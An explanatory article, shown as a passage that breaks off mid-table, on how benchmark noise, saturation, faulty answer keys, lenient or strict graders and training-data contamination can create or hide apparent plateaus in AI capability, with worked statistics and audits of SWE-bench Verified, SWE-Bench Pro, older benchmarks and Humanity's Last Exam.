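# Measurement artifacts that create or conceal apparent AI capability plateaus

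## How AI progress is measured and what a plateau claim says

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by comparing models' scores over time on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most of these models are large language models, which learn patterns from huge quantities of text and can then answer questions, write computer code or operate software. When the scores of successive models stop rising, commentators often conclude that AI has reached a plateau. They may be right, but models can also keep improving after a benchmark has stopped registering their gains. Scores also sometimes keep climbing after improvement in the models has slowed.

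Developers build a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples of general data. In the later stages, together called post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions, reason and act, often by rewarding good answers. Developers train a reasoning model to work through a problem at length before it answers, which takes more computing power ("compute") each time someone uses it. The best models available at a given date make up the frontier, and plateau claims are nearly always about the frontier.

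### How a model gets a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon of interest. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the correct one.

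Evaluators make many choices in turning a task into a published score. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a benchmark of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. An evaluator puts each question into a template that tells the model how to answer, sets the amount of randomness in the model's output, and sends the question to the model through its developer's service or another company's. A short program then picks out the letter the model chose and compares it with the answer key. The score is the share of questions answered correctly. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research organisation Epoch AI varied the template and the randomness for one open model and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, that spread was not statistically significant, and repeat runs with an unchanged set-up varied about as much.

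Choices about how a test is run matter more when the model has to act. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems in which the model must change real code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. The model works through a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and returns the results. Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold alone changed scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The set of problems can also vary. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 when it tested two of its models, because of infrastructure problems.

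Companies that host other developers' models sometimes cut answers off early or return errors, and Epoch AI found that they served a recent model noticeably worse than an established one. These faults lower the newest models' scores, which can make progress appear to have plateaued.

### From the score to the ability

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, performance across all the similar questions its makers might have chosen. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate precisely, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy.

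Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, widens the gap. A model that has seen a benchmark's contents, or only its format, may do better on it than on unseen material, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include nine countries and the European Union.

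Performance on the wider pool of questions differs from the ability the questions are supposed to test, which in turn differs from what people care about. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, treats this as two steps, from the measurement to the thing measured and from there to what matters. A mathematics benchmark measures a propensity to answer mathematics questions. That is related to being good at mathematics, which is related to being useful to a mathematician, but the three are different. Construct validity is how well a test fits the ability it claims to measure, and external validity is how well results under test conditions carry over to real ones.

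Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles from 2018 to 2024 and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Weak links in this chain do less harm to rankings than to claims about pace. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but that doesn't make them 50% better, and Lewis argues that AI scores deserve the same caution. A plateau claim is about pace, because it means that recent gains are smaller than earlier ones. It therefore needs a scale that shows how large each gain in ability is. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives an example of how a scale can fail to do this. A model that solves 60 more of FrontierMath's 300 hard mathematics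 problems than its predecessor scores 20 percentage points higher. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have picked up a single skill that 60 similar problems required.

### What "AI has plateaued" can mean

A claim that AI progress has plateaued can mean that scores on one test are flat, that general ability is flat, or that the return on one input, such as pretraining compute, has fallen.

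A plateau on one test is the easiest kind to establish and the least informative. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from history to genetics, was for years the standard test of language models. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that successive OpenAI models scored 43.9% (GPT-3, 2020), 86.4% (GPT-4, 2023), 88.7% (GPT-4o, 2024) and 90.2% (GPT-4.1, 2025). Scores rose 42.5 points in the first three years and 3.8 in the next two. This is a plateau on MMLU, but about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which puts the practical maximum near 93% and left little room for improvement. The benchmark was close to saturation, where the top models score near the ceiling and their scores no longer separate them statistically. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found saturation in nearly half of 60 benchmarks.

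The idea of general ability has some basis, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. This correlation lets Epoch AI combine many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To show that general ability is flat, someone would need flat results across many tests that still had room for higher scores. But benchmarks resemble one another, and *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests that twenty of them showing the same trend might amount to something like three data points. Classic benchmarks are mostly text-only, easy to grade and quick to complete. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* reports that many of these are now saturated, while tests that lack one of those features are far from saturated. Scores on many similar tests can therefore flatten at about the same time because the tests are saturated, even if general ability is still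 improving.

The third claim is about cause, specifically the return to one input such as pretraining compute. Suppose a developer raises pretraining compute tenfold twice, and on a trustworthy scale the first increase adds 10 points of ability and the second adds 5. The return to pretraining has halved. But if better post-training added nothing in the first period and 7 points in the second, the models gained 10 points and then 12, so overall progress sped up. Something like this may be happening, because a growing share of recent gains has come from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. To test the third claim, a researcher has to vary the one input and hold the others fixed, which a chart of released models does not do.

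The word "return" can also mislead. If every tenfold increase in compute produces the same gain, each extra dollar produces less than the one before, but yearly progress can still be steady if spending grows fast enough.

People easily confuse the three claims. The Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers often report benchmark results as though they were the same as general capabilities. This habit leads people to conclude from flat scores on one exam that AI as a whole has stalled. They draw the same conclusion just as quickly from a disappointing pretraining run. People also make the reverse mistake when they cite a rising composite score to rebut a claim about pretraining. The composite can rise for other reasons, so the claim may still be true.

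### False plateaus and hidden slowdowns

A false plateau occurs when scores stay nearly flat while the ability being measured is still improving. For example, a chemistry exam might have 200 questions, 12 of which have the wrong answer in the key. A model that got everything right would score 188 out of 200, or 94%. Three models, released a year apart, score 92.0%, 93.0% and 93.5%. On a harder chemistry exam, the same three score 22%, 41% and 63%. The models became far better at chemistry over those two years, but they gained only three questions on the first exam because the errors in its key kept them from scoring much higher.

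A hidden slowdown is a real slowdown in ability gains that rising scores conceal. For example, three yearly models might score 60%, 70% and 80% on a public programming test. If an independent group then wrote new problems of the same kind and difficulty, after all three models had finished training, the models might score 60%, 66% and 68% on them. Scores rise by 10 points a year on the public test, but on the new problems they rise by 6 points and then by 2, and 68% is too far below the maximum for a ceiling effect to explain the smaller gain. Contamination could explain the difference between the tests, as could benchmark-targeted training, which is training or tuning that raises scores on a benchmark by more than it raises the broader ability.

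Changes in the tests can also hide a slowdown, even when the scores are genuine. Benchmark makers design new tests to distinguish between current models. Lewis points out that if each new test were only a little harder than the last but covered a narrower range of ability, small real gains would produce large gains in score. A series of such tests could then suggest steady progress while improvement in ability slowed. If each new test instead covered a wider range, the scores would hide an acceleration.

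For real models, the second column of numbers isn't readily available, and the first is often ambiguous. Many frontier models score in the high 80s on MMLU, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether their abilities have converged or their developers have all been optimizing toward the same target.

### Why a bounded score must flatten

No model can score more than 100%. A model at 60% has 40 points left, so it can gain 10 points a year for at most four years, however fast the underlying ability grows. As long as scores do not fall, the yearly gain must eventually shrink toward zero.

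The usual way to model this is an S-shaped curve, the logistic function, which Epoch AI also uses for the ECI. In its simplest form

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(C − D)),

where C is the ability of the model and D the difficulty of the test, both in the same arbitrary units. When the two are equal the score is 50%. Let ability then rise by exactly one unit every year:

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in the year |
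|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | – |
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 2 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points |
| 3 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 points |
| 4 | 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 points |
| 5 | 5 | 99.3% | 1.1 points |

On a chart of scores, this looks like slowing progress, although the technology is improving at the same rate as before. The exact figures depend on the conventional choice of a logistic curve, but any curve capped at 100% must eventually level off.

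The same flattening makes high scores poor measures of ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives a toy calculation for FrontierMath's hardest tier, in which a score of 50% would determine a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within about 4. The calculation probably overstates the loss of precision, because it assumes that scores are equally noisy at every level, and in practice they tend to vary less near the extremes. Precision still falls near the top, because a large difference in ability there produces only a small difference in score.

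A curve that flattens near the 100% limit is therefore weak evidence of a plateau. It is not evidence of continued progress either, since models that had stopped improving would produce much the same curve. The limit cannot explain a curve that flattens at 40%, so someone has to find out whether the models have stalled or the remaining tasks are faulty.

### The order of the checks

The checks on a plateau claim have a natural order, because a fault found early can make the later checks pointless. The first check is whether the test can still separate the best models, and how high a score its errors allow. The second is the scale, since five points near the top of a test may represent more ability than five points in the middle, and a comparison over many years usually has to join several tests. The third is whether the scores are reliable, which involves retesting models on questions they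 cannot have seen and looking for signs of benchmark-targeted training.

The models compared also have to be alike in the respects that the claim assumes. A claim about pretraining, for instance, fails if one model had far more post-training than the other. There is little point in applying statistics to the trend until the scores have passed these checks. The trend may rest on only a few models and may lag months behind the newest ones. The last check is for what the tests omit, because an ability that no benchmark covers can improve quickly or stall without changing any score.

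## Checking whether a test can still tell the best models apart

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions, and another set of equally good questions would give a somewhat different score. If these chance differences are larger than the gains a new model could plausibly bring, flat scores are not evidence of a plateau.

### The error in one score

The standard error of a score is the typical size of its chance error. For a test that marks each answer right or wrong, it is

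standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n),

where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. The formula treats the questions as independent random draws from a large pool of similar ones. About 95% of the time, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of what the model would get on the whole pool. For a model that scores 93% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.93 × 0.07/198), or 1.8 points, so the 95% interval is plus or minus 3.6 points.

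The ordinary standard error formula understates the error when questions come in related groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated a standard error of 0.44 points on DROP with the ordinary formula and 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping.

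The standard error formula also fails on small tests and when scores are close to 0% or 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests of 100 questions and found that intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model solves all 15 problems on a mathematics test, the formula gives an error of zero. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which in this case runs from about 80% to 100%.

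Reported standard errors often leave out other sources of noise as well. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. At that rate, an interval reported as plus or minus 3 points should be plus or minus 5 to 7.5 points.

### The error in a difference

Claiming a plateau means comparing scores, each of which has its own error. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For two similar scores, that is about 1.4 times the standard error of either one.

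On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, updated in September 2026, the top three models scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The gap between first and third place is 0.75 points, or one and a half questions, which is about a third of its standard error of 2.2 points. By the same formula, a new model would have to get at least 196 of the 198 questions right to be significantly better than the leader. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and Artificial Analysis, another evaluator, lists it among legacy evaluations in its methods guide, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

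The calculation also works in reverse, to find how many questions a test needs. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For two models that answer separate sets of questions,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²,

where a and b are the two true scores. To tell 95% from 96%, this gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0384)/0.0001, or about 6,700 questions per model. GPQA Diamond has about one thirty-fourth of that number. On a test this small, two models that really differ by one point will usually show no significant difference, so the lack of one is very weak evidence that progress has stopped.

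### Comparing models question by question

Because models usually take the same test, an analyst can make a paired comparison, subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question. This makes small differences easier to detect because two good models tend to do badly on the same questions. If a test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall, and much of that effect cancels in the subtraction.

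Suppose model A scores 95% and model B 96%. Only B is right on 2% of the questions and only A on 1%, so they differ on 3%. The variance of the difference per question is then 0.03 − 0.01², or 0.0299, compared with 0.0859 in the unpaired case. This reduces the number of questions needed from 6,700 to about 2,350.

Real pairs of models may disagree more than this. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests, when each model answers each question once, the variance of the paired difference is about as large as the variance of one model's score alone. At 95%, this means a test needs about 3,700 questions, a little over half the unpaired number.

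An analyst needs each model's result on every question to do this, and a leaderboard that publishes only totals does not provide it.

### What repeated runs add

A model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Averaging several runs of a test reduces this noise, but not the error from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Averaging two answers per question cuts the variance of the score by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

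Repeats help more in a paired comparison, because pairing has already removed much of the error from the choice of questions. Wang found that most of what remains usually comes from variation in the models' answers. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with two models that each solve about half:

| Comparison | Smallest statistically significant gap |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
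| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2 to 4 points |

Variation between runs matters a great deal for models that act over many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. They tested each model with two scaffolds and two randomness settings, and ran each combination ten times. The best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, even though nothing had changed between runs. Scores still varied with the randomness setting at zero. In two runs at that setting, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) before its outputs diverged. In one run it then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved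 the problem.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median level of variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per model and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers apply only to benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the same 500 problems. NIST found that the ordinary formula gives unnecessarily wide intervals for benchmark accuracy but valid ones for generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider pool of problems.

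Repeated runs can also show differences in reliability. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models attempted 161 tasks about scientific images three times each. Some models solved similar numbers of tasks at least once but differed in how many they solved on all three attempts. A model can therefore become more reliable with little change in the number of tasks it can sometimes solve.

### An index of saturation

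Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure how many benchmarks have lost the power to separate the best models. They started from 190 benchmarks in developers' reports from January 2022 to November 2025, kept text-only ones in sustained use with adequate leaderboard data, and added others to fill gaps. For each of the final 60, they took the scores of the top five models and calculated

R = (top score − fifth score) / standard error of that difference

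saturation index = exp(−R²).

If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls toward 0. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of 0.9 or more "very high" saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 "high", 0.3 to 0.7 "moderate", 0.01 to 0.3 "low" and anything smaller "very low". They count a benchmark as saturated if its index is at least 0.7. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 meet this threshold, and 14 of those have an index of at least 0.9.

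The standard error in this index is not the ordinary one. Benchmark sizes ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and Akhtar and colleagues did not want the largest to dominate. They therefore replaced n with its square root, so a test of 500 questions counts as if it had about 22. The choice has a large effect on the results:

| Scores compared | Questions | Index with √n (default) | Index with full n |
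|---|---|---|---|
| 81% and 78% (invented) | 500 | 0.94, very high | 0.25, low |
| MATH-500, first and fifth: 99.2% and 98.2% | 500 | 0.92, very high | 0.14, low |
| GPQA Diamond, first and third in September 2026: 95.45% and 94.70% | 198 | 0.99, very high | 0.89, high |

For the invented scores, the default standard error of the difference is 12 points and the ordinary one is 2.6 points. GPQA Diamond counts as saturated with either one, but the verdict on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, depends on which is used.

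The default seems too pessimistic for large tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-written questions, the top five models' scores spanned 11.4 points. The default standard error is 9.3 points, so this gap is less than the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. If n were the full 2,500, the gap would be nearly nine standard errors. Using the full n is probably somewhat too optimistic, since it ignores related questions and other noise. But correcting for this on DROP increased the standard error by a factor of three, while the default increases it by a factor of seven on Humanity's Last Exam.

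The labels can also make a test seem better at separating models than it is. With the full n, the invented pair has "low" saturation, but its 3-point gap is only 1.2 standard errors, so an unpaired test would not separate the two models. R, calculated with the ordinary standard error, is a better guide than the label.

Akhtar and colleagues' sensitivity check shows the same problem. Switching from the square root to the full n left the benchmarks in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) stayed in the same category. Using the top three models instead of the top five kept 48.3% in the same category. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore fairly reliable, but the count of 29 is not. Because a larger effective n always lowers the index, using the full n could only reduce that count.

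### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated rather than saturated if its top models are statistically alike but well below the highest score it allows. The index doesn't distinguish between the two because it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the limit. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, gets an index of 0.99 with its top models at about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation. So the 29 "saturated" benchmarks include some that may still have room for higher scores.

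Stagnant scores alone don't establish a capability plateau. They could mean that models have stalled, that the test is too noisy to show their gains, or that faulty questions have lowered the highest achievable score. Stagnation can also end. Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as a case where a technical breakthrough can separate the models again.

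The index can't distinguish a permanent limit from a temporary one, because five models with similar scores would produce the same value in either case. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) found that most writing benchmarks had high index values with top scores well below the maximum, and took this as a sign of a limit no model can pass, because good writing depends partly on taste. Writing may have such a limit, but establishing it would require other evidence.

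### What predicted saturation

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. When Akhtar and colleagues put all the properties into one regression, age and test size had the most consistent effects, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated. The size result is partly built into the index, because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index even if the models' scores stay the same.

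Age also complicates most of the other comparisons. English-only benchmarks were saturated more often than multilingual ones, but they were also older, with an average age of 48.9 months compared with 32.9. Benchmarks with known quality problems were more saturated than the rest, but they were also older, at 51.5 months compared with 30.9. Heavily cited benchmarks were more saturated too, but the link was no longer significant after adjusting for age.

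Expert-written benchmarks were better than crowdsourced ones at still telling the best models apart, and Akhtar and colleagues report that this was true even among benchmarks of similar age. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and a single snapshot of leaderboards can't fully separate the effect of who wrote the questions from that of age.

Their most quoted negative result has the weakest support. They found no sign that keeping test questions private prevents saturation, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% Wilson interval for the saturation rate of private benchmarks would run from 15% to 85%, so privacy could greatly reduce saturation or greatly increase it. Private questions may still be worth having as a guard against contamination, which the index does not measure.

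## Estimating the highest score a flawed test allows

If the best models all score about 80% on a test, they may have stopped improving, or the remaining tasks may be so faulty that no model can pass them. To tell which, an analyst has to estimate the noise ceiling, which is the highest score a fully competent model could get given the test's incorrect answer keys, faulty graders and ambiguous tasks.

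### How faults move the ceiling

A wrong answer in the key lowers the highest score a model can get by solving every problem correctly, because its correct answer is marked wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) reports an example from SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems. The question begins with 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the official answer is 2. A model gets the mark only if it makes the same mistake or has memorised the key.

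An ambiguous question usually lowers the highest achievable score by less than the question is worth, because the model may happen to interpret it as the author intended. If it does so half the time, ten ambiguous questions in a 100-question test lower that score by five points on average.

Over-strict graders also lower the highest possible score. Coding benchmarks grade with automatic tests, which sometimes check for details missing from the task description. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description. A model that fixes the problem but gives the function a different name fails.

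Over-lenient graders, which accept wrong or incomplete work, raise the scores of weaker models without changing the highest possible score. This leaves less room for later scores to rise. If the grader accepts any attempt at 10 of 100 tasks, a model with no ability scores 10%.

One formula covers all of these cases:

score = (1 − f) × a + f × g,

where f is the share of tasks that are faulty, a is the share of sound tasks the model solves and g is the share of faulty tasks it passes. For a fully competent model a is 1, so the ceiling is 1 − f + f × g. Analysts often simplify this to 1 − f, the apparent ceiling, which assumes that no model passes a faulty task. If 15% of tasks are faulty, the apparent ceiling is 85%, but a competent model that passes a third of the faulty tasks will score 90%. An audit can estimate f. The value of g is harder to find, and it can differ from one model to the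 next.

### How to audit a test

Checking every task takes a lot of work, so auditors usually begin with a sample of the tasks that good models fail. Several people who know the field judge each task independently, and someone else settles their disagreements. The auditors then correct the faulty tasks or remove them. Correcting them takes more work, but removing them can narrow what the test covers if the faults cluster in one subject.

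Correcting a task also means correcting past scores. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that one fault was in the grader, so staff could regrade models' existing answers. The other was in the problem statement, so models had to try the corrected version. Epoch AI reran only models that had scored above 10%, so weaker models could not gain the point.

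Auditing only failures biases the estimate, because it finds faults that lower scores but misses those that raise them. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks and fails 100. Reviewers examine 50 of the failures and judge 30 (60%) to be faulty. Since failures make up 20% of the test, this implies that about 12% of all tasks are faulty in this way, for an apparent ceiling of 88%. Correcting these tasks can only raise the model's score.

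An audit of failures alone would miss tasks where the grader accepted bad work. If the reviewers also examined 50 of the tasks the model passed, they might find two such errors. At that rate, 4% of the model's passes, or about 3.2 points of its 80% score, would be undeserved.

The estimated ceiling also has sampling error. If 30 of 50 sampled failures involve faulty tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for the fault rate among failures runs from 46% to 72%. This puts the apparent ceiling between about 86% and 91%, a wide range if the top models are only a point or two apart.

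### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up subset of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark whose problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. Evaluators check each solution with two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set checks whether the model has fixed the problem, and the other checks whether the rest of the software still works. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and used the results to select the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

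The best score on these 500 tasks later rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

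The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82. In their judgement, these faults made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. In another 18.8%, they checked for functions that the task description left out. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests covered three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

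If these 82 tasks were the only faulty ones, they would make up 16.4% of the benchmark and put the apparent ceiling at 83.6%. The best score was then only 2.7 points below it. Whether models were still improving depends on how many of the faulty tasks they passed:

| Faulty tasks passed | Failure rate on the 418 sound tasks, earlier model (74.9%) | Later model (80.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| None by either model | 10.4% | 3.2% |
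| 31 by the later model only | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| 31 by each model | 17.8% | 10.6% |

In the first case, failures on sound tasks fell by more than two thirds, and the slow rise in the score was a false plateau. But models do pass faulty tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks its reviewers had judged almost impossible. The model that scored 80.9% may not have been GPT-5.2, but if it also passed 31 faulty tasks and the earlier model passed none, there was no gain on sound tasks.

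The six-point rise amounts to 30 tasks. An analyst with a list of the faulty tasks and both models' results on each could count how many more of them the later model passed than the earlier one. If both models passed the same number of faulty tasks, all 30 extra passes were on sound tasks.

A model can pass an almost impossible task from memory. The tests for one such task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI traced that information to the release notes.

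To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. It gave GPT-5 the correct fix and 15 turns to draw out what each model had memorized. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of the task's description and fix, including the line numbers.

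OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training, and stopped reporting scores. The evidence for memorisation is strong, but OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks affected or estimate how much of the six-point rise came from memorisation. The slow rise in scores and the ceiling calculation are therefore both poor evidence of whether coding ability has plateaued.

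### SWE-Bench Pro and scores above the apparent ceiling

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. An automated filter examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately.

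The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

The best model scored 80.3% even though 30% of the tasks were broken, which would seem to limit scores to 70%. The engineers counted 482 sound tasks and 249 broken ones. The model passed about 587 tasks in all, so by their count it must have passed at least 105 broken ones.

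Lenient grading explains some of this. For 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Even if the model passed all 69, it must have passed at least 36 tasks with other faults. It may have guessed unstated requirements or remembered the original fixes, or the reviewers may have labelled some difficult but passable tasks as broken. Memorization probably mattered less than on SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI's checks found far fewer cases of contamination on SWE-Bench Pro and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

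But broken tasks can't account for the whole rise. Going from 23.3% to 80.3% means passing about 417 more tasks. Even if the earlier model failed all 249 broken tasks and the later one passed them all, at least 168 of the extra passes were on sound tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, where the gain was 30 tasks and about 82 were faulty, this reasoning can't rule out that faulty tasks account for the whole gain.

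### Real failures among the label errors

Vendrow and colleagues' work on older benchmarks gives more direct evidence of how often models pass faulty questions. They revised samples from fifteen popular benchmarks to produce what they call "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed badly written questions. Five of the fifteen show how much the results varied:

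| Benchmark | Questions checked | Faulty questions found | Average errors per model, before | Average errors per model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 300 | 27 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| TabFact (reading tables) | 200 | 30 | 17.3 | 4.3 |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 20.5 | 19.5 |
| Winograd WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

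On GSM8K, 27 faulty questions out of 300 give an apparent ceiling of 91%, but the models averaged 96.6% before the revision. They made about ten errors each, and faults accounted for only about five of those, so on average they passed about 22 of the 27 faulty questions. Many of these questions were flawed in ways that still let a model guess what the author meant. For instance, one mentions ten cattle stalls in one sentence and twenty in another. When reviewers apply a strict standard for faults, 1 − f can be well below the true ceiling.

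After the revision, almost every model still made genuine mistakes on almost every benchmark. Developers had stopped using many of these benchmarks because they assumed that the last few errors were label noise. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the errors did come from faulty questions, but on the high-school mathematics questions only 5% did.

Some of these mistakes followed a pattern. When a division problem had no remainder and its answer was a prime number, one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rounded the answer up to the next whole number 20% of the time. Three models named the first event more than 85% of the time when asked which of two events happened second. Scores stuck at 95% may therefore conceal a weakness that developers have not fixed, and an analyst who attributes the remaining 5% to noise will miss it.

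Reviewers who inspect only the questions that some model got wrong can miss faulty ones, such as an ambiguous question that every model reads the way its author did. Vendrow and colleagues therefore describe their counts of faulty questions as lower bounds.

Auditors also make mistakes. For MMLU-Redux, a 2024 project, 14 experts re-annotated part of the MMLU exam. Vendrow and colleagues had independently checked 100 of the same questions and agreed with the experts on all but one, where an expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. MMLU's practical maximum of about 93% is an average over subjects. In Vendrow and colleagues' sample of 270 high-school mathematics questions, only 2 were faulty, so the ceiling in that subject is about 99%.

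### Humanity's Last Exam

The way makers choose questions can concentrate faults in a benchmark. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected questions that leading models could not answer. They offered $500,000 in prizes, tested each submission on several models and rejected it if the models succeeded. They logged more than 70,000 attempts and sent about 13,000 questions on to human review.

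A question with a wrong answer key gets through this filter easily, because the models' correct answers count as failures. Suppose 70,000 different questions had come in, 5% with wrong keys, and all 3,500 of those got through. They would have made up 27% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. The real figure is unknown, partly because some of the attempts may have been repeated tries at the same question.

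Human review could have removed most of these questions, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each one and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The article covers an audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. FutureHouse compared the exam's chemistry and biology answers with published research and found about 29% of them incorrect or misleading. Scale AI then ran its own checks and found an error rate of 18%.

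*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba and its Qwen AI group, checked all 2,500 questions using expert reviews and repeated attempts by several models. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two groups of experts independently proposed corrections and a third made the final decision, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain because the experts disagreed or lacked the knowledge to settle them.

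Zhai and colleagues then tested eight models on the text-only questions, before and after the corrections, and tabulated the scores of seven:

| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 7.8 points |
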